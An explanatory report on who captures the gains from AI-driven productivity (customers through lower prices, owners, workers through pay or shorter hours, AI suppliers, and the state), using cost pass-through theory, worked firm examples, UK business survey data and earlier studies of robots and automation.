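# Who captures the gains from AI productivity: lower prices, higher profits, better pay or a shorter working week

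## Where can the money and time saved by AI go?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can let a firm make what it made before with fewer hours of work. Each unit then costs less to produce, and somebody gets the difference. Economists have studied how such gains divide since long before AI, because every labour-saving technology raises the same question. The question became pressing again after 2022, when chatbots and other tools built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, code and answer questions) spread through offices. Michael Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described one future in which workers, households and communities share the gains and another in which they go to a small group of firms and investors. Some company leaders have promised something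 more specific: a four-day week, meaning about 32 hours over four days at full pay. (A compressed week, which squeezes the usual 40 hours into four days, saves nobody any work.)

### Who can receive a gain

Customers gain when the price falls or when the product improves at the same price. Economists measure both gains with consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. Someone who would pay 120 for a product priced at 100 has a surplus of 20. If the price falls to 90, or the product improves until it is worth 130 to that buyer, the surplus rises to 30. Only the price cut shows up in the firm's accounts. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the subject, notes that standard economic statistics can likewise miss better search results or faster customer service.

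Some of the gain may already be going into better quality. According to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), US companies reported that AI raised their output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI imply a much smaller rise. The researchers think the likely reasons are output that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue does not yet reflect. Executives may also overrate their own projects.

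Owners gain through higher profit. Workers can gain in three ways: more pay, shorter hours, or the same hours at an easier pace. When a firm pays its workers part of its extra profit, economists call this rent sharing, and it is not automatic. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) accepts that controlled studies show large gains on single tasks, but argues that this is not evidence that workers will get the surplus. Whether they do depends partly on how hard firms compete for customers and how much bargaining power workers have.

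The companies that sell AI take a share too. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled AI as an input that a foreign monopolist sells to a country's firms. The monopolist may be able to extract the surplus its technology creates. It can charge a usage fee, which raises the cost of each extra unit its customers make and so keeps their prices up, or a flat access fee, which doesn't change that cost but makes it less worthwhile for new firms to enter the market. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist relies more on the other. Competition among sellers would weaken their ability to extract the surplus, and Barr allows that AI could become a cheap commodity.

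AI suppliers already take in large sums. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to a summary of its stock-market filing in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). But *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, so revenue is a poor guide to what a supplier keeps.

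Finally, the state takes part of the other shares through taxes on profits, wages and sales, and can pass it on. Whether this is enough to compensate the losers depends on timing. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an AI monopolist whose product replaces some workers. At first, a tax on the monopolist's profit cannot fully compensate those workers, because the profit is smaller than their wage loss. When AI's productivity is a small distance x above the level at which firms start to adopt it, the wage loss is roughly proportional to x and the profit to x squared, which is much smaller. In the model's simulations, profit exceeds the wage loss only once AI has become much more productive.

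### One firm, one saving

A hypothetical firm shows how these claims compete. It sells 10,000 units a year at 100 each, for total sales of 1,000,000. Its ten employees each work 40 hours a week and earn 60,000 a year, so payroll is 600,000. Other costs are 250,000, which leaves a profit of 150,000.

Now AI cuts the labour needed for the same output by 20 percent, which frees 120,000 of payroll. The AI costs 20,000 a year, so the net saving is 100,000.

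The 20 percent figure keeps the sums simple and is not a forecast. US executives cited in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent over three years. The AI bill of 2,000 per employee is more realistic. The same researchers found that US firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. But more than half expected to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. These sums include hardware, training and IT support, so AI companies receive only part of the money.

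The firm can put its saving to four main uses:

| | Before AI | Lower price | Higher profit | Higher pay | 32-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payroll | 600,000 | 480,000 | 480,000 | 580,000 | 600,000 |
| Other costs | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| AI bill | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Profit | 150,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 130,000 |
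| Staff | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Weekly hours each | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Pay per person | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 72,500 | 60,000 |

If the whole saving goes to customers, the price falls by 10 percent and profit stays the same. If it goes to owners, profit rises from 150,000 to 250,000, and a 25 percent profit tax would take 25,000 of the increase. If it goes to pay, the eight people who remain get about 21 percent more. In all three cases two people have lost their jobs, and the firm's books don't include their loss.

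If the firm shortens the week instead, ten people working 32 hours a week put in 320 hours, the same as eight people working 40. Nobody has to leave, everybody keeps a full salary, and the firm produces as much as before. But payroll doesn't fall, so there is no saving to cover the cost of the AI, and profit drops by 20,000. To get that back, the owners would need to raise the price by 2 percent or cut pay by about 3 percent. Profit falls by the same amount if everyone stays at 40 hours and works at a gentler pace, so a firm can become slightly less profitable even when AI helps its staff do their tasks faster.

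A firm cannot spend the same saving twice. Suppose the firm cuts its price by 10 percent and also moves everyone to 32 hours at full pay. With sales of 900,000 and costs of 870,000, its profit falls to 30,000. If it combines the price cut with the 21 percent pay rise for eight staff, profit is 50,000. It can split the saving, say 50,000 for customers and 25,000 each for owners and staff, but then each gets a fraction of what the table shows. Public statements tend to list the benefits together. Michelle Alexopoulos, a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, said in a speech that AI could make businesses more competitive, raise wages and save consumers money, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country’s Ailing Productivity* (2026). All three can happen in part if firms split the saving.

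A company can distribute only the gains it generates, as *Who profits from productivity gains?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, explains. In the early 1970s the Centre d'Études des Revenus et des Coûts, a French public research centre, built a method called "surplus accounting" on this constraint. The state railway, gas, electricity and coal companies were the first to use it. The method separates changes in the quantities a firm buys and sells from changes in the prices it pays and charges, which shows how the productivity gain is divided among customers, staff, suppliers and owners.

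A firm can, however, generate more by growing. With AI the same ten people could make 12,500 units in their old hours. If the price falls to 90 and the firm sells every unit, sales are 1,125,000. If the AI bill grows with output to 25,000 and other costs do not change, profit is 250,000, with cheaper goods and no lost jobs. But the firm has to sell 25 percent more units after a 10 percent price cut, which many markets will not allow. The freed hours also go into extra output, so the working week is no shorter. This case matters in practice because *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, found that gains from AI seem to come mainly through innovation and demand rather than cost cutting.

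The AI bill can also use up the saving. If it came to 120,000 a year, the supplier would get the whole saving. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that computing costs his team far more than its employees do, as reported in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). His team is an extreme case because it works on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

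### Costs, markups and margins

How much of a saving goes into lower prices depends partly on whether it reduces marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, or fixed cost, which does not change with the amount produced. If the invented firm's 250,000 of other costs are fixed, such as rent, and its payroll rises and falls with output, its marginal cost before AI is 60 per unit. With AI, the labour in each unit costs 48. If the firm pays for AI by use, marginal cost falls to 50. If it pays a flat subscription, marginal cost falls to 48 and the 20,000 subscription becomes a fixed cost.

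The markup is price divided by marginal cost, here 100 divided by 60, or about 1.67. The profit margin is profit as a share of sales, here 15 percent. Both can mislead when a firm passes savings on to customers, and a rising margin does not by itself show that owners have kept the gain. In the table's lower-price column, customers receive the whole 100,000 and profit does not change, yet the margin rises from 15 to 16.7 percent because sales fall.

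The productivity gain also depends on how it is measured. Labour productivity is output, or value added, per worker or per hour. In the 32-hour firm, output per hour is up by 25 percent, but output per worker has not changed. Total factor productivity compares output with the combined inputs of labour, capital, materials and, here, AI. It rises by about 13 percent, because the firm now needs inputs worth 750,000 at the old prices, down from 850,000.

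### What moves a price

These pieces fit into one identity. The growth of a price equals the growth of the prices of the inputs, each weighted by its share of cost, minus the growth of total factor productivity, plus any growth in the markup:

Δp = Σ sᵢ Δwᵢ − Δa + Δm

Here Δp is the growth of the output price, sᵢ is input i's share of cost, Δwᵢ is the growth of that input's price, Δa is the growth of total factor productivity, and Δm is the growth of the markup. The growth rates are logarithmic, so they add up exactly, and they are close to ordinary percentages when changes are small.

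Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, use the version without the markup for US industries. They explain that if a producer can charge less while its inputs cost the same, its production process must have improved. Diewert and Fox (2026), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the Measurement of Markups and Productivity*, add the markup by letting firms charge more than their costs. They measure it over average cost, the total cost per unit, because marginal cost is hard to observe. Their markup is therefore much smaller than estimates over marginal cost, and the two can move differently when fixed costs are large.

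In the invented firm, productivity grows by 12.5 percent in logarithms. If owners keep the saving, the markup over average cost rises by 12.5 percent and the price does not change. If staff get it as pay, input prices rise by 12.5 percent and the price again does not change. A shorter week at full pay counts as a 25 percent rise in the hourly price of labour. If customers get the saving, the price falls by 10.5 percent, which is the productivity gain less a small rise in the markup. A slowly rising price may therefore reflect better production, lower wages or a thinner markup, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

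### Measuring who uses AI

To connect any of this with AI, researchers have to decide which firms or industries count as users. Adoption usually means reported use, and the rate depends heavily on the question asked. Barrero and colleagues put adoption at 78 percent of US firms, based on a survey of executives. Fortune (2026) reported that 50.6 percent of US companies pay for an AI subscription, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. Alexopoulos cited a rate of about 12 percent for Canadian firms in 2025. Differences in country, date and sample explain some of the gap, and a firm whose staff use free chatbots may count as a user in one measure but not in another.

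Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school degree or less. Barr also cites estimates of exposure, meaning how many of a job's or industry's tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Estimated exposure is higher for educated and better-paid workers, but the estimates don't show whether AI will replace those workers or make them more valuable.

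Once they have identified the AI users, many studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose prices in industries that use a lot of AI grew by 2 percent a year before it arrived and 3 percent after, while prices elsewhere went from growing 2.5 percent a year to 5 percent. Price growth rose by 1 point in the AI-using industries and 2.5 points in the others, so the estimate is that AI slowed price growth by 1.5 points a year. Highfill and Samuels apply this method to 61 private industries. They compare the quarter of industries that used AI most, according to Census survey data, with the rest, looking at how each group changed between 1997–2021 and 2022–2023. The estimate measures AI's effect only if, without AI, price growth in both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is hard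 to assume for 2022 and 2023, when inflation after the pandemic hit industries very unevenly.

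## How much of a cost saving should reach the price, in theory?

Economists worked out most of the answer while studying taxes. A tax of 1 per unit raises a firm's marginal cost by 1, and a cost saving has the opposite effect, so the theory of who bears a tax also explains who gains when production gets cheaper. Its central measure is the pass-through rate, the change in price divided by the change in cost per unit that caused it. A firm that saves 10 on each unit and cuts its price by 5 has a pass-through rate of 0.5.

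A firm can pass on almost none of a cost saving or cut its price by much more than the saving, depending on how buyers react to price, how costs change with output, how strongly firms compete and how many of them have made the same saving.

### Many sellers

Under perfect competition there are so many sellers of the same product that none of them can move the price alone. Let p be the price that buyers pay, and let c be an extra cost that every seller has on each unit. It starts at zero, and a negative c is a saving. Sellers keep p − c, and the price settles where buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell:

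D(p) = S(p − c)

Now c changes by a small amount dc, and the price responds by dp. Purchases change by D′dp, where D′ is the slope of demand. Output changes by S′(dp − dc), where S′ is the slope of supply. Purchases and output have to stay equal, so these two changes are equal as well, and solving for dp/dc gives the pass-through rate, ρ:

ρ = S′ / (S′ − D′) = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage by which output rises when the price sellers receive rises by 1 percent. If εD is 1 and εS is 3, the share of a cost saving that reaches the price is 0.75. If both are 1, it is 0.5.

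When sellers cannot easily expand, cheaper production adds little output to the market, so the price hardly falls and sellers keep most of the saving. When they can expand as much as they like at the same marginal cost, εS is infinite and the pass-through rate is 1, because any seller who kept part of the saving would lose its customers to one who charged less.

### One seller

Even a monopolist usually passes on part of a cost saving, because a lower cost makes extra sales more profitable. If demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, buyers take 30 units at a price of 70. Revenue is Q(100 − Q), and one more unit adds about 100 − 2Q to it. This marginal revenue falls twice as fast as the price, because selling one more unit means charging less for all the others. Profit is highest where marginal revenue equals marginal cost.

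Suppose a monopolist faces the demand curve P = 100 − Q, so its marginal revenue is 100 − 2Q. It maximises profit where marginal revenue equals marginal cost. At a marginal cost of 40, it sells 30 units at 70 and makes a profit of 900. If AI lowers the marginal cost to 30, it sells 35 units at 65 and makes a profit of 1,225. The price falls by 5 when the cost falls by 10, so the pass-through rate is 0.5.

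Profit rises by 325. If the monopolist had left its price at 70, it would have gained only 300, or 10 on each of its 30 units. Cutting the price loses 5 on each of those units, or 150 in all, but the five extra units earn 35 each, or 175. Consumer surplus rises from 450 to 612.5, a gain of 162.5. In this example, buyers therefore get a third of the combined gain, even though the pass-through rate is one half.

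With many competing sellers and the same demand and costs, the price would fall from 40 to 30, buyers would take 70 units instead of 60, and their surplus would rise by 650. The sellers would make no profit before or after the cost cut.

The monopolist passes on half of a cost saving when demand is a straight line, but with a differently shaped demand curve it can cut its price by more than the saving. If a 1 percent price rise always reduces its sales by 3 percent, its most profitable price is 1.5 times marginal cost. When that cost falls by 10, from 40 to 30, the price falls by 15, from 60 to 45. If the monopolist sold 30 units at the old price, it now sells 71. Its profit rises by 467 and buyers gain 700.

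The difference lies in the curvature of demand. On a straight line, every price cut of 1 brings in the same number of extra sales. On a curve with constant elasticity, each further cut brings in more than the one before, so it pays to keep cutting. For a monopolist with constant marginal cost, the formula is

ρ = 1 / (1 + κ)

where κ measures curvature. It is 1 for a straight line. It is 0 if each price cut of 1 raises sales by the same percentage, which makes the pass-through rate exactly 1. With a constant elasticity of ε it is −1/ε, so an elasticity of 3 gives 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5.

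κ can't be observed directly, and RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK competition authority, found little work that had estimated the curvature of demand in practice. Economists can still make an educated guess from the type of product. Weyl and Fabinger's *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (2012) suggests that niche products, which some people value far more than others do, have the kind of demand that leads to high pass-through, while products that save every buyer about the same amount of money are likely to have low pass-through. Many business services look like the second type, but this is a guess about whole categories and could easily be wrong for a particular service.

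Studies also report pass-through in two units. The rate used here compares absolute changes in price and cost, while a pass-through elasticity compares percentage changes. In the straight-line example, the cost fell by 25 percent and the price by 7 percent, so the elasticity is 0.29 although the rate is 0.5. In the constant-elasticity example, both fell by 25 percent, so the elasticity is 1 and the rate is 1.5. The RBB review notes that a firm that keeps a constant percentage margin over its marginal cost always has an elasticity of 1. That can make it look as if the firm passes on exactly what it saves, when its price falls by more than its cost.

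### A few sellers

Most markets lie somewhere between these extremes. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, the published version of the same work, cover them all with one number for how firms behave. This conduct parameter, θ, is the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of demand. It is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. If n identical firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce while taking the others' output as given (economists call this Cournot competition), θ is 1/n. The general formula is

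ρ = 1 / (1 + θκ + (εD − θ)/εS + θ/εθ)

The θκ term is the curvature effect from monopoly, which weakens as competition gets stronger. The next term accounts for marginal costs that rise with output, and it is zero if they are constant. In the last term, εθ describes how conduct changes with output, and the term is zero if conduct stays the same. When θ is 0, the formula becomes the one for perfect competition.

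For every 1 saved on a unit, buyers gain ρ and firms gain 1 − (1 − θ)ρ. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which demand is P = 100 − Q and every firm's marginal cost falls from 40 to 30.

| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Pass-through rate | Buyers gain | Firms gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 65 | 0.5 | 162.5 | 325 |
| 2 | 60 | 53.3 | 0.67 | 289 | 289 |
| 4 | 52 | 44 | 0.8 | 416 | 208 |
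| Very many | 40 | 30 | 1 | 650 | 0 |

With two sellers, buyers get half of the gain, and with four they get two thirds. These firms sell identical products, but firms that sell similar ones and compete on price often pass on more of a cost saving than their θ suggests. When prices in the industry are high, buyers mainly compare each product with not buying at all. When prices fall, more buyers are choosing between rival products, so competition gets tougher and pushes prices down further. The last term of the formula captures this effect.

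However, more competition can reduce pass-through. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2019) shows that the usual intuition, that competition raises pass-through, depends on constant marginal costs. If marginal costs rise even modestly with output, more intense competition reduces pass-through in the normal case where the rate is below 1. The general formula allows for this because, with the elasticities held fixed, a lower θ shrinks the curvature term but enlarges the supply term. RBB's review likewise found that a wide range of rates is possible even under monopoly and perfect competition. An observed pass-through rate is therefore weak evidence of how competitive a market is.

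Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected part of the 2013 paper. They found that its formulas for what happens when an outside quantity of the product enters a market hold only in special cases. The correction concerns the welfare effects of competition and price discrimination, and does not affect the pass-through formulas used here.

### One adopter or the whole industry

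The table assumed that every firm's costs fell at once, but some firms adopt AI earlier than others, and some save much more from it.

The four-seller example shows how much this matters. If a firm sells one more unit, it earns the price minus its marginal cost on that unit, but it also pushes the price down by 1 on everything it already sells. So it expands until its output equals P − c. Adding up the output of all n firms and putting the total into the demand curve gives the price:

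P = (100 + sum of all firms' marginal costs) / (n + 1)

If one of n firms saves 10, the price falls by 10/(n + 1), and if all of them save 10, it falls by 10n/(n + 1). With four firms, the pass-through rate is 0.2 for a saving made by one firm and 0.8 for a saving shared by the whole industry. The gap widens as the number of firms grows, and with 19 firms the rates are 0.05 and 0.95.

| Firms with the saving | Price | Profit of each adopter | Profit of each non-adopter | Consumer surplus |
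|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | – | 144 | 1,152 |
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 48 | 324 | 64 | 1,352 |
| 3 | 46 | 256 | 36 | 1,458 |
| 4 | 44 | 196 | – | 1,568 |

The first adopter's profit nearly triples, while the price falls by only 4 percent, so the owners appear to be taking almost all the gain. By the time the fourth firm adopts, the first has lost four fifths of its extra profit to lower prices, and buyers have received two thirds of the total gain. Only the number of adopters has changed, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same industry depending on when they measure it.

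The table also shows why studies that compare adopters' prices with their rivals' can miss a price effect. All four firms sell the same product at the same price at every stage, so when AI lowers that price, even a rival that has saved nothing has to charge less. Comparing the firms would show no difference, but comparing industries would pick up the effect. Adoption rates don't show how far along an industry is either, because a firm counts as an adopter whether AI has cut its costs by 1 percent or 20 percent.

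RBB's review found some empirical support for the prediction that industry-wide savings reach prices more fully than one firm's savings do, but no clear evidence on the size of the difference. It also found that firms facing the same cost change differed widely in how much of it they passed on, which a textbook model with identical firms does not allow for.

Many firms that use AI do not sell to the public, so a saving may have to pass through several prices before it reaches shoppers. Suppose an accounting firm passes on 80% of a saving to its client, a retailer, which passes on half of what it receives. Shoppers then get 40% of the original saving. If both firms passed on more than they saved, shoppers would receive more than the accounting firm's original saving.

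### Savings in fixed costs

The savings so far have all been in marginal cost. A fixed cost doesn't affect the monopolist's best price, since it is the same at every price. If the monopolist in the example also paid 200 a year for its accounts department and AI cut this to 100, its best price would still be 70 and it would keep the whole saving of 100.

Competition can pass on a saving in fixed costs, but only by changing the number of firms. Suppose each of the four rivals, with marginal costs of 40, also has fixed costs of 144, which equal its earnings from sales after marginal costs. AI then cuts the fixed costs to 100. The price stays at 52 and each firm makes a profit of 44. That profit attracts a fifth firm, the price falls to 50, and each of the five now earns 100, which just covers its fixed costs. Buyers gain 98, but only once the new firm enters. If a patent, a licence or a strong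 brand keeps newcomers out, buyers gain nothing.

This matters for AI because one of its main uses so far is programming, and the cost of writing a program does not depend on how many copies the seller sells. How a firm pays for AI also matters. The marginal cost of the invented firm with ten employees fell by 10 if it paid for AI by use and by 12 if it paid a flat subscription, so at a pass-through rate of 0.5 its price would fall by 5 if it paid by use and by 6 if it subscribed.

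Firms don't always separate fixed from variable costs as a textbook would. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Merchant Interchange Fee Umbrella Proceedings* (2024), part of the UK's litigation over card fees, an economist testified that pass-on of the charge shops pay to accept cards was likely to depend on whether they had treated it as a fixed or a variable cost when they set their prices. A firm that sets its price by adding a percentage to its average cost will pass on some fixed costs too, and RBB's review advises checking this case by case.

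### Slow and lopsided prices

The formulas compare settled prices before and after a change in costs, and ignore how long prices take to adjust. Changing a price costs money. *Appendix 7.2* to the UK's energy market investigation lists updating billing systems, informing customers and possible damage to a supplier's reputation. The large energy companies could in principle have changed their standard variable tariffs every month, but they typically did so less often. US executives expect small productivity gains from AI, and a firm may not issue a new price list for a saving that small. This is less of a problem for firms that use software to set their prices.

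Contracts also delay price cuts. If a supplier's contracts run for three years and a third of them come up for renewal each year, a price cut of 5 lowers the average price by only about 1.7 after the first round of renewals. Clients who pay by the hour, though, see their bills fall with the hours unless the firm raises its rate.

Prices also tend to rise faster when costs go up than they fall when costs go down. Motorists have long complained about this at petrol stations. In 2000 Sam Peltzman showed that the pattern was close to universal, and as common in industries with many competitors as in those with few. Later research suggests it is more limited. Chen et al. (2008) studied prices at a large US supermarket chain and found that small increases were more common than small decreases, with no such imbalance among larger changes. RBB's review concluded that the asymmetry may last for a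 while but does not persist over the longer term.

Ritz (2015), in *The Simple Economics of Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through*, argues that simple price theory can explain the asymmetry even under perfect competition, so it need not be a sign of collusion or weak competition. For example, suppose competing sellers have a marginal cost of 40 and a combined capacity of 60 units, and demand is again P = 100 − Q. They sell 60 units at 40. If the cost rises by 10, the price rises by 10 and sales drop to 50. If the cost falls by 10, sellers can't produce more, so the price stays at 40 and they keep the saving until someone adds capacity. AI that frees up staff may raise capacity as well as cut the cost, in which case the price can fall sooner.

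Inflation makes this friction less important. A firm that raises its prices every year can pass on a saving by raising them less, without announcing a cut. UK firms expected to raise their prices by 3.8 percent over the coming year, according to Business Quarter's *UK businesses anticipate persistent pricing pressures* (2026). If AI saved such a firm the equivalent of 1 percent of its price and it passed on half, it would raise its prices by 3.3 percent instead, and its customers would probably not notice the gain.

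### How UK firms absorbed two cost rises

Surveys can show what managers say they do when costs change, and the UK has recently had two large changes to ask about. In April 2025 the government raised employer National Insurance contributions, a tax that employers pay on wages. In 2026 a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. By late October, oil cost around 70 percent more than before the conflict, according to Financial News' *Firms raise year-ahead inflation expectations to 3.5% after Bank Rate rises* (2026). The Decision Maker Panel, run by the Bank of England with King's College London and the University of Nottingham, surveys finance chiefs at about 2,000 British businesses.

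The payroll-tax answers are averages for August to October 2025 from the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2025). The energy-shock answers come from the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026) for June, webindia123's *UK firms lower expected price increases to 3.7% over next year* (2026) for September and the Financial News report for October. Firms could choose more than one answer.

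| Share of firms | Payroll tax, 2025 | Energy, June 2026 | Energy, September 2026 | Energy, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 37% | 56% | 57% | 68% |
| Lower profit margins | 64% | 66% | 70% | – |
| Lower employment | 44% | – | – | – |
| Lower wages | 17% | 19% | – | – |

In both cases, about two thirds of firms named lower margins, but many more expected to raise prices because of energy than had done so because of the tax. One reason, according to pass-through theory, is that higher energy prices raise costs for nearly every firm at once, including many foreign competitors, so they are close to the industry-wide case. A British payroll tax raises costs most for labour-intensive firms and does not affect foreign rivals. A firm can also reduce its payroll-tax bill by employing fewer people, and many did. According to the Decision Maker Panel's summary, employment kept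 growing at around 2.1 percent a year among firms that said they had not cut staff in response, while the panel as a whole reported a slight fall in employment in late 2025. Some of that gap probably exists because firms that were already doing well were less likely to cut staff.

The two answers are not directly comparable, though, because the tax question covered what firms had done and the energy question covered what they expected to do over the next 12 months. Expectations can also change quickly. The share of firms planning price rises jumped by 11 points between September and October. Over roughly the same period, the average price rise that firms expected over the next year went only from 3.7 to 3.8 percent, but those figures are three-month averages, which smooth out sudden changes. The 68 percent is not a pass-through rate, because the survey measures how many firms react, not how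 much of the cost each one passes on.

The answers about margins are hard to interpret, because a profit margin can fall even when customers pay the whole cost increase, just as it can rise when they get the whole saving. A firm whose unit cost rises from 80 to 90 and whose price rises from 100 to 110 could truthfully report both higher prices and a lower margin. Some of the squeeze is probably real, though. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says firms are cutting costs and margins to absorb energy bills*, reports that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said firms were cutting staff and squeezing margins to absorb energy costs.

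Even if most firms let their margins shrink when costs rise, these results may not mean that most would let them grow when AI cuts costs. Energy prices rise for everyone within the same few weeks, while AI savings spread unevenly over years. With four rivals, that difference alone can reduce the pass-through rate from 0.8 to 0.2. Payroll and energy bills also mostly vary with output, whereas some of the costs AI saves are fixed.

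Firms are also under more pressure to pass on a cost rise than a saving. A firm that earns 3 percent on its sales cannot absorb a 5 percent cost rise for long, so it has to raise its price, cut back elsewhere or close. If its costs fall instead, its owners can keep the saving until a rival undercuts them. Customers expect to pay more when they read about rising oil prices or taxes, but few know how much AI has saved their suppliers, so they have little reason to ask for a discount.

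## Who gained when earlier technologies cut costs?

In the United States, customers received most of the gains from new technology in the second half of the twentieth century. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that businesses kept 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation as profit between 1948 and 2001, which he called a "minuscule fraction". Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) explains that total surplus is roughly the value of innovation to society minus the cost of producing it.

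Company accounts don't separate the profit on innovation from ordinary profit, so Nordhaus inferred it from how profits and prices moved with productivity across the non-farm business economy. He estimated that businesses kept about 7 percent of a gain at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year. If an innovation is worth 100 to society every year, the innovator collects 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 by the tenth. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the innovator's profits are worth about 2.2 percent of its total value to society.

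Nordhaus's estimate of the share innovators kept is an average over every improvement in the economy, including many that no business could have charged for, and some innovators kept far more. It relies on a judgement about how quickly profits shrink, and the data stop in 2001, before a few technology companies grew to their present size. Nordhaus credited the rest of the gain to consumers. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. But across a whole economy consumers and workers are largely the same people, so the estimate doesn't separate the gain from cheaper goods and the gain from higher pay.

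### Robots, machines and prices

Industrial robots are a closer comparison with AI, because they do tasks that people used to do. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied the spread of robots in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. The data covered 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing (Graetz and Michaels, *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*).

Industries that are already doing well may buy more robots, which would make robots look more useful than they are. To get round this, Graetz and Michaels used the fact that robots are much better at some tasks than at others. An industry with many workers doing tasks that robots do well had a strong reason to buy robots as they improved, whether or not its sales were growing.

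They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, measured as value added per hour worked, or about 5 percent over the 14 years. Total factor productivity also rose, and output prices fell compared with industries that used fewer robots. In a 2015 version, which IZA's *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs* summarises, they also found that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on labour's share of income. If that share holds steady, pay and profit grow in about the same proportion, so customers, owners and the average worker all seem to have gained. Low-skilled workers did not, because robots appeared to reduce both their hours and the total wages firms paid them.

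In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (2022), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues used France's unusually detailed records on firms to study automation. They followed manufacturers from 1995 to 2017 and examined what followed their largest investments in industrial equipment. On average, these investments nearly tripled the value of the equipment on a firm's balance sheet. Over the next four years, the firm's export prices fell by about 10 percent.

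Firms often invest because demand for their products is rising, so the researchers also needed a reason to invest that was unrelated to a firm's own market, and they found one in trade. French firms tend to stay with the same foreign machine makers. Those that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main supplier for an average of 13.2 years. If Dutch makers of food machinery improve, French food companies that already buy from them benefit more than rivals that buy elsewhere. The researchers measured such improvements from the machine makers' sales to other EU countries and Switzerland, which depend little on French firms' demand.

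| Effect of 10 percent more industrial equipment | On the firm | On the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.7% | +8% to +10% |
| Employment | +3.7% | +9% |
| Profit | +8% to +11% | +17% to +19%, very imprecise |
| Hourly wages | No clear change | No clear change |
| Prices | −1% (exports) | −1% to −2% |

The price estimates are the weakest part of the table. They come from simpler comparisons because the trade method was not precise enough to measure price changes directly. The researchers also calculated what price change would explain the growth in industry sales and got a similar result, a fall of 1.2 to 2.5 percent.

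Customers and owners both gained in this study, but the researchers had no data on unit costs, so they could not calculate what share of the cost saving firms passed on through lower prices. Profits grew at least twice as fast as sales, so margins widened. Firms may have kept part of the saving or spread their fixed costs over more output. Poorer households probably gained more from the lower prices than richer ones did, because the industries that rely most on this equipment sell to customers with lower incomes.

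### Why the French studies disagree

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues used customs records from 1994 to 2013 to identify French manufacturers that imported industrial robots. In the 2020 draft of their paper, *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, they found that robots raised productivity but had only a weak effect on sales. They concluded that firms had probably kept part of the gain by raising their markups instead of passing it all on to customers.

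This conclusion assumes that demand responds strongly to price. If the elasticity of demand is 4, a firm that cuts its price by 5 percent raises its revenue by about 17 percent, so a firm whose costs fall but whose revenue hardly changes has probably not cut its price by much. But if the elasticity is 1.5, the same price cut raises revenue by only about 3 percent, so a firm whose revenue hardly changes may still have cut its price.

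The claim about prices does not appear in the abstract or introduction of Bonfiglioli and colleagues' 2023 draft, or in the abstract of their 2024 article in *The Economic Journal*. The study is therefore poor evidence on prices in either direction.

Of the 57,110 manufacturers in its 2023 draft, 859 imported robots. These firms had been growing faster than others for years before buying them, which made it look as if robots created jobs. The researchers then compared firms by how exposed they were to automation. A firm was highly exposed if many of its workers did tasks that robots could do and its industry was well suited to robots. The main finding is that the more exposed firms lost more jobs than the others. Their value added per worker rose.

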